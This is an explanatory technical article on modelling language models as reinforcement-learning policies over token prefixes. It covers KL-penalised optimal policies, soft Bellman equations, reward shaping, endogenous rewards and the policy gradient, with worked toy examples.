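# Language models as policies over token trajectories: the prefix as state in RLHF and preference optimisation

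## What does it mean to call a language model a policy?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the network takes the text so far as input and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program draws one of them, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of choices, where each choice changes the situation for the next and a numerical reward may arrive only at the end. Its central object is the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is a policy in this sense because it gives the probability of each next token, which is the action, given the text so far, which is the state.

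Calling a language model a policy provides exact definitions for a practical problem. Companies that build chat assistants score whole responses and then adjust the network to make high-scoring responses more likely, but the network only outputs a distribution over the next token. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked for decades on how to connect a late score to the early choices that led to it. The label doesn't imply that a model has aims or plans, since a network with random weights and a table of word frequencies are also policies.

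### From next tokens to whole responses

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of a response y. The prefix sₜ consists of the prompt and every response token before the t-th, so s₁ is just the prompt. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole response under a policy π as a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | s₁) × π(y₂ | s₂) × … × π(yₙ | sₙ)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the full prefix. The last token, yₙ, is an end-of-sequence token. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, add it to the vocabulary so that the product defines a distribution over sequences of every length. Choosing to stop therefore has its own probability, just as choosing any other token does.

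A toy model has a vocabulary of two ordinary tokens, a and b, and every response contains exactly two of them before it ends. The first token is a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. The second is a or b with probability 0.5 each, whatever came first. The responses "aa" and "ab" therefore each have probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while "ba" and "bb" each have probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

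The four response probabilities also determine the next-token probabilities. Adding the probabilities of "ba" and "bb" gives 0.2, the probability that the first token is b. Dividing the 0.1 for "bb" by 0.2 gives 0.5, the probability of b at the prefix "b". Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, set out this procedure for responses of any length up to a fixed maximum. They sum the response probabilities over the last token, then over the one before it, and so on back to the prompt. Dividing the sum for each prefix by the sum for the prefix one token shorter gives the next-token probability. This establishes a one-to-one correspondence between distributions over whole responses and sets of next-token distributions. The proof assumes that every response has a probability above zero, which rules out division by zero, and that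 the model must stop at the maximum length.

So training cannot change how often a model gives certain responses without changing its next-token probabilities at some prefixes, or vice versa. The correspondence also shows that next-token probabilities can take later tokens into account, contrary to a common impression. In the toy model, the 0.2 for an initial b is the total probability of all responses that start with b. If a distribution over whole responses favours good endings, the matching next-token distribution favours tokens that are likely to lead to them, starting from the first step. Blondel and colleagues take this as a partial explanation of how such models can plan ahead. But their result concerns what a table of probabilities could hold. The number of responses to sum over grows exponentially with length, and no theorem guarantees that a network of a given size will learn the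 right values.

### The parts of the decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a decision problem in which the current state and action determine the distribution of the next state and the reward. The table matches the parts of an MDP to text generation, using an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) in which a model completes a sentence about the sky.

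| Part of the MDP | In text generation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The prompt | "The color of the sky" |
| State | The prefix: prompt plus response tokens so far | "The color of the sky is" |
| Action | One token from the vocabulary | "blue" |
| Transition | Append the token to the prefix | "The color of the sky is blue" |
| Policy | The model's next-token distribution | The probabilities of "blue", "grey" and every other token |
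| End of the episode | The end-of-sequence token, or a length limit | The model stops after "blue" |
| Reward | A score, usually for the finished response only | 1 if a checker accepts the answer, 0 if not |

The whole sequence of prefixes and tokens from the prompt to the end is a trajectory.

When the state is the whole prefix, the Markov condition holds automatically, because the state contains all of the preceding text. A model whose state was only the latest token would badly violate the condition, since the next word can depend on something many pages back. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) calls sequence generation non-Markovian even though it defines the state as all the tokens so far, but this is a difference in terminology. The drawback of using the whole prefix is that states are long and almost never repeat. In practice, their length is also limited by the context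 window, the longest text that the network can read at once.

This MDP differs from those of robotics or board games in its number of actions and its transitions. The vocabulary of Meta's early LLaMA models has 32,000 tokens (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*) and that of Llama 3 has 128,000 (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*), while a video game may offer a dozen actions. When a robot moves its arm, where the arm will end up is uncertain, but adding a token to a prefix produces exactly one new prefix, which is known in advance. As long as no user or tool adds text, all the randomness comes from the policy. A researcher can also return to any prefix and sample another continuation as often as the computing budget allows, which few physical systems permit.

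Many reinforcement learning problems also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. In problems that never end, this keeps the sum of rewards finite. Language model responses do end, and Yang and colleagues find that nearly all training systems for language models set γ to 1, so a correct answer counts the same after 300 tokens as after 3,000. With γ = 0.999 and a single reward of 1 on the last token, the first token would get credit for about 0.74 in the shorter response and about 0.05 in the longer one. A discount would therefore favor shorter responses, and Yang and colleagues consider it a largely unexplored way to control length.

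### Sampling settings are part of the policy

The network outputs a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Most programs first divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. In the toy model, the first token's probabilities change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06, and the probability of "bb" falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. In the limit of zero temperature, the program always picks the most likely token, so it never produces "bb".

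Truncated sampling has a more severe effect because it can make some responses impossible. One version keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, only "a" remains at the start of the toy response, so "bb" has probability zero. This violates the condition that every response be possible, and the response probabilities no longer determine what the model would do at the prefix "b".

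The policy that runs is the network together with its sampling settings. A company that measures rewards at temperature 1 and then serves users at a lower temperature, or with truncated sampling, has released a different policy from the one it measured. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) avoided this mismatch by dividing their starting model's logits by a temperature below 1 before reinforcement learning began, then sampling and training at temperature 1. This made the lower-temperature distribution the starting policy.

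### Reward, value and advantage

A reward is a number attached to a step. In most training of language models every step has reward zero except the last, where the score of the finished response arrives. The value of a prefix, V(s), is the reward that one can expect from there on if the given policy writes the rest. The Q-value of a token at a prefix, Q(s, a), is the expected reward after that token, again with the policy writing the rest. The advantage is the difference between them:

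A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better a token is than expected at a given prefix. Bahdanau and colleagues defined value and Q-value for unfinished translations, using a standard translation score as the reward.

Suppose that in the toy model "bb" earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. At the start the value is 0.1, the probability of writing "bb". If the first token is b, the value rises to 0.5, because the second token is then b half the time. The Q-value of an initial b is 0.5 and its advantage is 0.4. An initial a makes the reward impossible, so its Q-value is 0 and its advantage is −0.1. The advantages average to 0 when weighted by each token's probability: 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. At the prefix "b", a second b has an advantage of 0.5.

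Because appending a token leads to one known prefix, the Q-value of a token here is the value of the prefix it creates, and its advantage is the change in value from one prefix to the next. Along "bb" the advantages add up to 0.9, which is the final reward of 1 minus the 0.1 expected at the start. Exact advantages would thus fully divide a single score, minus its expected value, among the tokens. Nobody can compute them exactly for real models, because that would require averaging over every possible continuation.

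These quantities depend on both the prefix and the policy. If training raised the probability of b at the prefix "b" from 0.5 to 0.9, the Q-value of an initial b would also rise from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the first token itself had not changed. Whether a token is a good choice therefore depends on how well the model can continue from it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π is from a reference model ρ. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] over responses sampled from π, and it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. By the chain rule, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, so the divergence over whole responses is the expected sum of the next-token divergences at the prefixes π visits. If the toy model is the reference, and a tuned model differs only in beginning with a or b equally often, the divergence is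 0.5 × log (0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log (0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives about 0.19, so the divergence depends on which one is the reference. When training penalises this divergence, value means expected reward minus the penalty.

### From imitation to human feedback

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, uses no reward. The developer adjusts the network on a large body of text so that, at each position, the token that actually came next becomes more probable. In reinforcement learning terms this is imitation, because each position supplies a state, the prefix, and the action that a human writer took there. Sun and van der Schaar describe behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, as collecting pairs of states and actions from an expert and fitting the policy to them by supervised learning. Chaudhari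 and colleagues show that the pretraining objective also minimises the KL divergence of the model from the distribution of the corpus. This divergence is averaged over text that people wrote, so the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to a token that a person chose. The prefixes in training also come from other writers, whereas a model in use has to continue its own text, where early errors can lead to more.

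Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies the missing reward. Developers first tune the pretrained model on example responses, using the same next-token objective as before. Next they show people two responses to the same prompt and record the preferred one, which gives a preference pair. They then fit a reward model r to these pairs. This is a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which sets the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ at 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. In the last stage the language model π generates responses, and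 a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]. The second term is the KL penalty, and its weight β sets how strongly it discourages departures from the reference model ρ. In the outline given in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), ρ is the model from the first stage. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update.

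The states, actions and transitions follow from how the model writes, but neither the chain rule nor the table of states and actions determines the reward r. The reward depends on what people want from the model and on how well a second network has learned that. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe text generation as an MDP without a reward function, and they count even automatic marking of mathematics among the rewards that somebody has to construct from data.

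### Early history

The idea is older than large language models. In *Search-based Structured Prediction*, Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) treated tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence as a series of decisions. Their state was the input together with the outputs chosen so far. They called their classifier a policy because its outputs affect the inputs it receives later, as in reinforcement learning.

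A few years later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to neural text generation in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained models for translation, summarisation and image captioning directly on the scores researchers used to evaluate them. These scores compare a complete output with a human reference, so they could serve as a reward at the end of the sequence. The action was the next word, and the state was the recurrent network's internal memory, a vector that summarises the words so far. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 already allow 10⁴⁰ sequences, so a policy that starts at random will practically never find a good one. They therefore started with a model that had already learned to imitate human text and introduced the reward gradually. Later methods also train a model to imitate human text before they introduce a reward.

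Researchers began treating the prefix itself as the state in 2016. Bahdanau and colleagues did so in July, when they trained a second network to predict values. In September, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) also wrote out the deterministic transition in *SeqGAN*. Their reward was the output of a network trained to tell real sequences from generated ones. To score an unfinished sequence, they had the model complete it several times and averaged the outputs, which gives a direct estimate of a Q-value. In November, Jaques and colleagues added a penalty for divergence from a pretrained model, because they worried that a hand-made reward would erase what the network had learned from data. They worked on melodies and on strings that describe molecules.

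In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined these ideas with human judgements. They called the language model a "probabilistic policy", took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues, and trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with PPO. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, a choice rule that reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options. With 5,000 such comparisons, people preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. The labels were noisy. On sentiment, the researchers' own choices matched the labellers' only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. For summarisation, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting models mostly copied sentences from the article, perhaps because labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

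Three months later, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) described such models as "policies where actions are symbols and states are sequence prefixes". They adapted reinforcement learning algorithms to obtain a policy whose responses followed a given distribution, rather than to maximise a reward, which would tend to concentrate the model on a few sequences. Yang and colleagues date the first use of reinforcement learning on large language models at scale to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO.

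## What is the best policy when reward is traded against closeness to the original model?

In the last stage of RLHF, the quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ ρ)

where ρ is the reference model, β is the penalty weight and E is the average over responses y sampled from the policy π. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. With the penalty, a short formula gives the best policy exactly. It has one version for whole responses and another for single tokens.

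### The optimum over whole responses

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call this kind of distribution an energy-based model, because a function scores each complete object and its probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

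The proof takes two steps. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Substituting this into J makes the reference model cancel:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and the maximum value of J is β log Z(x). Tan and Hong (2025) use a similar rewriting in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* and point out that the formula follows from the objective alone. PPO and any other algorithm that maximises J therefore have the same target, π*.

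Suppose the reference is the toy model from the previous section, which writes "aa" and "ab" with probability 0.4 each, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.1 each. If β is 1 and the reward is ln 7 (about 1.95) for "bb" and 0 for every other response, the factor exp(r/β) is 7 for "bb" and 1 for the rest. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 1.6. Dividing by 1.6 gives 0.25 for "aa", 0.25 for "ab", 0.0625 for "ba" and 0.4375 for "bb".

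The first token is therefore b with probability 0.0625 + 0.4375 = 0.5, up from 0.2. After an initial b, the second token is b with probability 0.4375 / 0.5 = 0.875, up from 0.5. After an initial a, the second token is still a or b with equal probability. The table compares this optimum with three other policies.

| Policy | First token is b | b after b | Expected reward | KL from reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
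| Reference model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Counts only the immediate reward | 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Optimum | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Always writes "bb" | 1 | 1 | 1.95 | 2.30 | −0.36 |

Always writing "bb" earns the most reward, but its penalty is so large that the unchanged reference model does better overall. The optimal policy still writes "aa" a quarter of the time because the reference model writes it often.

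The penalty weight β controls how far the optimum moves from the reference model. For "bb", β = 0.5 gives a factor of 49 and raises the probability to 0.84, while β = 2 gives a factor of about 2.6 and a probability of only 0.23. As β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, and as β grows, it returns to the reference model. For any two responses, the optimum multiplies the reference model's probability ratio by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β, so only differences in reward matter, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the reference model gives a response probability zero, the optimum does too, for any finite reward.

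### The same optimum, one token at a time

A language model can't apply the formula directly, because it chooses individual tokens rather than whole responses. But the KL divergence over responses is a sum of next-token divergences, so a choice at a late prefix affects only the reward and penalty from that point on. We can therefore optimise the last choice on its own, then the one before it, and so on back to the prompt.

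At the toy prefix "b", one choice between two outcomes remains, which is a small version of the original problem. The best achievable reward minus penalty from there is ln(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7) = ln 4, or about 1.39. At the prefix "a", no reward is available, so the value is 0. These two values can replace everything after the first token when calculating the first choice. Multiplying each token's reference probability by the exponential of its value gives 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8 for "a" and 0.2 × exp(ln 4) = 0.8 for "b", so both tokens get probability 0.5. This matches the calculation over whole responses.

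For the general case, let sa be the prefix s with the token a added, and let r(s, a) be the reward for adding it. The value of a finished response is zero. For every other prefix:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa)

V(s) = β log Σₐ ρ(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π*(a | s) = ρ(a | s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

The first two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state under the best policy is its highest Q-value. Here it is a "soft" maximum of the Q-values, which lies between their average under the reference model and their true maximum. At the toy prefix "b", the average is 0.97, the maximum is 1.95 and the soft value is 1.39. The soft value is also the optimal policy's average reward from that prefix minus the divergence penalty, which is 0.875 × 1.95 − 0.32.

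The third line shows that the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) equals β log [π*(a | s) / ρ(a | s)], so a token is more likely under π* than under ρ exactly when its advantage is positive. Because V includes the penalty for the current choice and Q doesn't, the average advantage under π* is the penalty at that prefix, rather than zero as it would be without a penalty.

The token formula and the response formula give the same distribution. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response gives ρ(y | x) × exp(A/β), where A is the sum of the advantages. Each advantage is r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s). In the sum, the value of every intermediate prefix is added once and subtracted once, so A is the total reward r(x, y) minus V(x). The product is therefore ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / exp(V(x)/β), which is the response formula with Z(x) = exp(V(x)/β).

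In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) credit the general form of this solution to Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. They write it slightly differently, adding β log ρ(a | s) to the Q-value so that the reference model drops out of the other two lines. In most decision problems the equation is hard to solve because a state can recur, which makes its value depend on itself. The usual method repeats the calculation until the values settle, using a discount factor below 1 to guarantee that they do. A prefix can't recur within a response because each step makes it longer, so one backward pass gives the exact solution without a discount, as Blondel and colleagues note.

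The value term V(sa) lets the policy account for later tokens. Without it, a policy that used only the immediate reward would still choose the second token correctly, because the reward arrives there. But it would leave the probability of b as the first token at 0.2, since an initial b earns nothing by itself. In the table, this policy's expected reward is less than half the optimum's.

### Easy to write down, hard to sample

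The response formula can also be read as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under it, then rescales. The reference model supplies the prior, and exp(r/β) acts as the strength of the evidence. In the toy model, the prior odds of "bb" against everything else are 1 to 9. The evidence multiplies these odds by 7, giving odds of 7 to 9 and a probability of 7/16, or 0.4375. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue for this reading in their 2022 paper, *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*.

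The optimal policy is the distribution of the reference model's responses, given that a hypothetical judge accepted them. The judge accepts "bb" every time and any other response one time in seven. Halving β squares these acceptance probabilities, as if the judge had to accept each response twice, independently.

We can also use the judge to sample from the optimum, by drawing responses from the reference model until one passes. In the toy model about 23% pass, but for a real model the rate can be too low to be practical. If a typical response scores 2 points below the best possible one and β is 0.1, it passes about once in 485 million attempts. Computing Z(x) directly is no easier, because the sum covers every possible response. Blondel and colleagues also consider Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts with one response and changes it in many small random steps. The steps have to run one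 after another, and in practice researchers stop before the samples are independent.

The backward pass has the same problem. According to Blondel and colleagues, it takes on the order of Kᵀ operations, where K is the vocabulary size and T is the maximum length. When the state is the full prefix, every prefix is a different state and needs its own calculation. If the model saw only the latest token, many prefixes would share a state, and the pass would take on the order of T × K² operations.

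This is why developers need training even though they know the form of π*. By the proof above, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), and Z(x) enters J only as a constant that π can't affect. A training algorithm can therefore sample from its current policy, score the responses, and move towards π* without computing Z(x). Blondel and colleagues describe this as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one, which generates one token at a time. They also mention probabilistic inference methods as an alternative, citing Korbak and colleagues for the connection. One such method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, extends many partial responses in parallel and uses estimates of their future value to decide which to keep.

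### Different ways to spread one reward

The toy calculation placed the reward on the second token, but the response formula depends only on the total reward. A developer could give part of the reward earlier, or subtract some and add it back later, without changing the optimum, as long as each complete response keeps the same total.

The different ways of spreading a total have a simple structure. Let r and r′ be two token-level rewards with equal totals for every complete response. For each prefix s, let Φ(s) be the sum of the differences r′ − r over the response tokens already in s. Only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to a given prefix, namely the tokens it contains, so Φ(s) is a single well-defined number. Adding a token a changes the running sum by exactly the difference at that step, and therefore

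r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(sa) − Φ(s)

Φ is zero at the prompt because no response tokens have been added, and zero at the end of the response because the totals agree. Reinforcement learning researchers call Φ a potential function and the change from r to r′ potential-based reward shaping. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues for the proof that this shaping does not change the optimal policy. For a language model, the optimal probability of a token depends only on the advantage and the reference model. The advantage is the difference between Q(s, a) and V(s), and it does not change because both fall by Φ(s).

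Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimum for the same ρ and β, solving the response formula for the reward shows that their totals can differ only by a constant for each prompt. Their token-level rewards then differ by a potential function, which may be non-zero at the prompt.

The tree of prefixes also lets a developer divide any score for a whole response among its tokens, in any proportions, because two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same prefix. In a board game, by contrast, two orders of moves can lead to the same position, and the rewards after that position have to be the same for both. A score that depended on the order of moves might then be impossible to divide into rewards for individual positions and moves.

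Shaping does change what a policy learns if it counts only the immediate reward, as three ways of spreading the toy reward show. If all of ln 7 comes with the end-of-sequence token, this policy learns nothing, because the response has to end after two tokens anyway. If the reward comes with the second b, the policy learns the second token but not the first. The third way gives ln 4 for an initial b, then adds ln 7 − ln 4 if the second token is also b or deducts ln 4 if it is a. The policy is then optimal, with a probability of 0.5 for an initial b and 0.875 for a second b.

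In the third case, the reward for the first b equals the value of the prefix "b". With the right potential function, then, the immediate reward already accounts for later rewards. But finding that function requires the values, and computing them is the hard part of the original problem. Shaping can't improve the best policy, though it can make that policy much easier to find.

### What the equivalence shows about looking ahead

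Blondel and colleagues, in a paper they revised in May 2026, extend the one-to-one correspondence from the previous section to the scores behind the distributions. For this result they set β to 1 and replace the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, which amounts to leaving out the reference model. Given rewards for individual tokens, the backward pass produces next-token scores q(s, a) that a network could use as logits. In the other direction, the reward for a token is

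r(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(sa)

where V(sa) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over all possible next tokens. For the end-of-sequence token, the reward is just q. This direction is cheap. Its cost is on the order of K × T for a response, and a computer can handle all positions at once.

The correspondence has a consequence for teacher forcing, the pretraining method in which every prefix comes from the true text. Blondel and colleagues prove that, for any data distribution, the lowest possible loss under teacher forcing equals the lowest possible loss for a model that scores whole responses. They cite a 2024 paper in which Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that next-token training is inherently short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective can't be at fault because its minimum takes the future into account, so a model that plans badly must have failed to reach that minimum.

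They also bound how much harm imperfect scores can do. The KL divergence between the model's distribution and the target is at most 2T times the largest error in any score at any prefix. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 20, whereas the optimal toy policy is only 0.38 away from its reference. Two distributions with a divergence of 20 can be almost entirely different, so for long responses the bound guarantees little unless the scores are extremely accurate. The average error on prefixes the model visits could be much smaller than the largest error, and the real divergence could then be far below the bound.

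Existing theory about transformers, the networks behind current language models, implies that for any desired accuracy, there is a transformer that reaches it. The transformer's width must grow with the vocabulary, and the theory doesn't provide a method for finding its weights.

In their experiments, Blondel and colleagues used very small languages so that they could compute every sum exactly. One has 8 tokens and sequences of length 4, giving 4,096 possible sequences. The other has 4 tokens and sequences of length 8, giving 65,536. For each language, they trained a network that scores whole sequences and a network that predicts one token at a time. The smaller networks had 3,633 parameters and the larger ones 76,609. Both kinds reached the same minimum, and their losses stayed close throughout training. They then used the backward pass to convert the whole-sequence network's scores into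 next-token scores. The token-by-token network's logits converged to these scores, apart from a constant at each prefix that doesn't affect the probabilities.

The one exception was when nearly all the probability belonged to a single sequence. The distributions still converged but the logits didn't, because once a token's probability is close to 1, even a large change in its logit barely changes the distribution.

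These tests confirm the algebra and show that gradient training can find the solution when the language is tiny. They don't show that a large model would find it. The networks learned from the exact probability of every possible sequence, while a large model trains on only a very small fraction of possible texts and has to generalise to the rest. The targets were also known distributions over sequences, so the experiments didn't test learning from a reward.

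The limitations that Blondel and colleagues list suggest that next-token scores can be much harder to compute than the reward. A reward function can process the finished response in any order, but the next-token scores have to be computed from the prefix alone, and they have to combine the reward for the current token with the value of all its possible continuations. For example, if a prompt asks for the prime factors of a very large number, checking a proposed answer takes a few multiplications, but choosing the first digit correctly requires already knowing the factors. The optimal next-token probabilities still exist, but a network may be unable to compute them in one step. Writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer might help, and Blondel and colleagues leave its effect to future work.

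Blondel and colleagues make a bolder claim in their summary for general readers on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They write that a model that learns to predict the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its entire response in advance. This claim depends largely on the word "perfectly", and no real model meets that condition.

### Every model is optimal for some reward

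So far the reward came first and the optimal policy followed from it. The calculation also works in reverse. Take any policy π that gives every response a positive probability, along with any reference model ρ of the same kind, and define the reward as

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

The factor exp(r/β) is then π/ρ. Multiplying it by ρ gives π, so Z(x) is 1 and π is the optimal policy for this reward. The argument works for any π, including a model tuned with RLHF, one trained only on text, and a network with random weights. Rafailov and colleagues prove the token-level version and conclude that a language model is always optimal for some reward. They add that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

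Being the optimal policy for some reward is no evidence that a language model has a goal, because a random network is also optimal for some reward. The reward in the formula has one adjustable number for every response, exactly as many as are needed to reproduce the policy. It is the model's behaviour expressed in different units, so it can't be used to predict anything that the model's probabilities don't already contain.

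Knowing how a model was trained can justify treating the formula's result as the reward the developer used. If the developer tuned ρ with a particular β and training reached the optimum, then β log [π/ρ] equals that reward, up to a constant for each prompt. In the toy model, the log ratio is ln 4.375 for "bb" and ln 0.625 for "aa", and the difference is ln 7, as it should be. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this inversion to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

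In *Generalist Reward Models* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a powerful general reward model, so developers can avoid some of the cost of collecting human preferences. They call this built-in reward the endogenous reward and prove that it is equivalent to a reward obtained by offline inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour without trying out new behaviour. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof assumes that the training text consists of nearly optimal expert demonstrations and that adding a token leads to one known prefix. The model's logits then serve as optimal Q-values, and the reward is r(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(sa), the same conversion that Blondel and colleagues use.

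*LC-ERD* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, repeats the core of the proof. Next-token training fits logits to make the recorded text as probable as possible. Offline inverse reinforcement learning fits Q-values to best explain the same text as an expert's choices. Both maximise the same function, so they have the same solutions.

The algebra is sound, but it shows how little the extraction adds for complete responses. Without a discount, summing the extracted rewards along a response makes the intermediate values cancel, as they did above. The total is

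log π(y | x) + V(x)

For a given prompt, V(x) is constant, so the endogenous reward ranks complete responses exactly as the model's own probabilities do. In the toy reference model, "aa" gets a higher reward than "bb" only because the model writes it more often. The individual token rewards are even less definite, because adding a constant to all the logits at one prefix moves reward from one token to the next without changing the policy. This is another case of potential-based shaping.

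If we train the model further on this reward, with the same model as the reference and β equal to 1, the response formula squares each probability and rescales. In the toy model, "aa" and "ab" rise from 0.4 to 0.47 each, while "ba" and "bb" fall from 0.1 to 0.03. The responses that were already more probable become even more so, which is an improvement only if they are also the better ones.

The premise about expert demonstrations is meant to ensure this. If people wrote the training text in nearly optimal pursuit of a goal, then text to which the model assigns high probability is likely to serve that goal. The premise may be reasonable for a collection of carefully checked solutions to maths problems. It's much less plausible for a general collection of web pages, where some mistakes are common for reasons unrelated to quality. Sun and van der Schaar also point out that offline methods can't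 explore behaviour missing from the demonstrations. For a response unlike anything in the training text, the extracted reward depends entirely on how the network generalises.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies a similar equivalence to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. The method extracts a reward for each token and uses shaping to remove the value term. It then measures the reward relative to a chosen baseline before using it for reinforcement learning. The baseline is extra information that isn't contained in the model's probabilities. Different baselines can produce different rewards from the same model, and the equivalence doesn't determine which is right.

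The endogenous reward doesn't overturn the argument, because it exists for every model, including those trained on worthless text, and its usefulness depends on the data. To test whether a reward explains a model's behaviour, a researcher has to restrict the candidate rewards so that some models would fit none of them. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) takes a step in this direction. It treats a model tuned with RLHF as the expert and looks for a reward that is a weighted sum of text features, computed by a single linear layer on top of the original model's internal representation.

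A reward this simple can't reproduce arbitrary behaviour, so a good fit would be informative, especially on prompts not used in the fitting. But the fitting procedure penalises a reward more heavily for ranking toxic text above non-toxic text than for other errors. A fitted reward that disfavours toxicity may therefore partly reflect the procedure as well as the tuned model's behaviour.

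## How does one score for a whole response train individual tokens?

Developers can't compute the optimal policy for a real model, so they move towards it in small steps. Each step changes the network's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises the average score fastest, which is the gradient (written ∇) of the average score with respect to θ. The policy gradient formula expresses this gradient in terms of next-token probabilities.

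### The policy gradient

Leaving the KL penalty aside for now, the average score for a prompt is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all responses y. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(y | x) × r(x, y). Since ∇π = π × ∇ log π, this sum is an average over the model's own responses:

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

The probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

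∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)]

A developer can estimate the right-hand side by sampling responses, scoring them and averaging. The formula uses the score but not its derivative, so a person or a program that checks answers can supply the score. Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE.

In a general MDP, the probability of a trajectory also contains a factor for each transition, which adds a term for each transition to the logarithm. For a robot these factors are unknown, but they don't depend on θ, so the gradients of their terms are zero. In text generation the terms themselves are zero, because appending a token produces the next prefix with probability 1, and log 1 = 0.

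At each prefix, the gradient of log π(yₜ | sₜ) pushes the chosen token's logit up by 1 minus its probability and every other token's logit down by that token's probability. A chosen token with probability 0.2 therefore gets a push of 0.8, while one with probability 0.99 gets only 0.01. The response's score multiplies all these pushes.

Every token in a response gets the same multiplier, whether or not it helped, so the formula separates good tokens from bad ones only on average. A token's Q-value is the average score over all the ways the model might continue after it. In the original toy model, where "bb" earns 1 and every other response earns 0, an initial b has a multiplier of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its Q-value is 0.5. An initial a always has a multiplier of 0.

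### Noise and baselines

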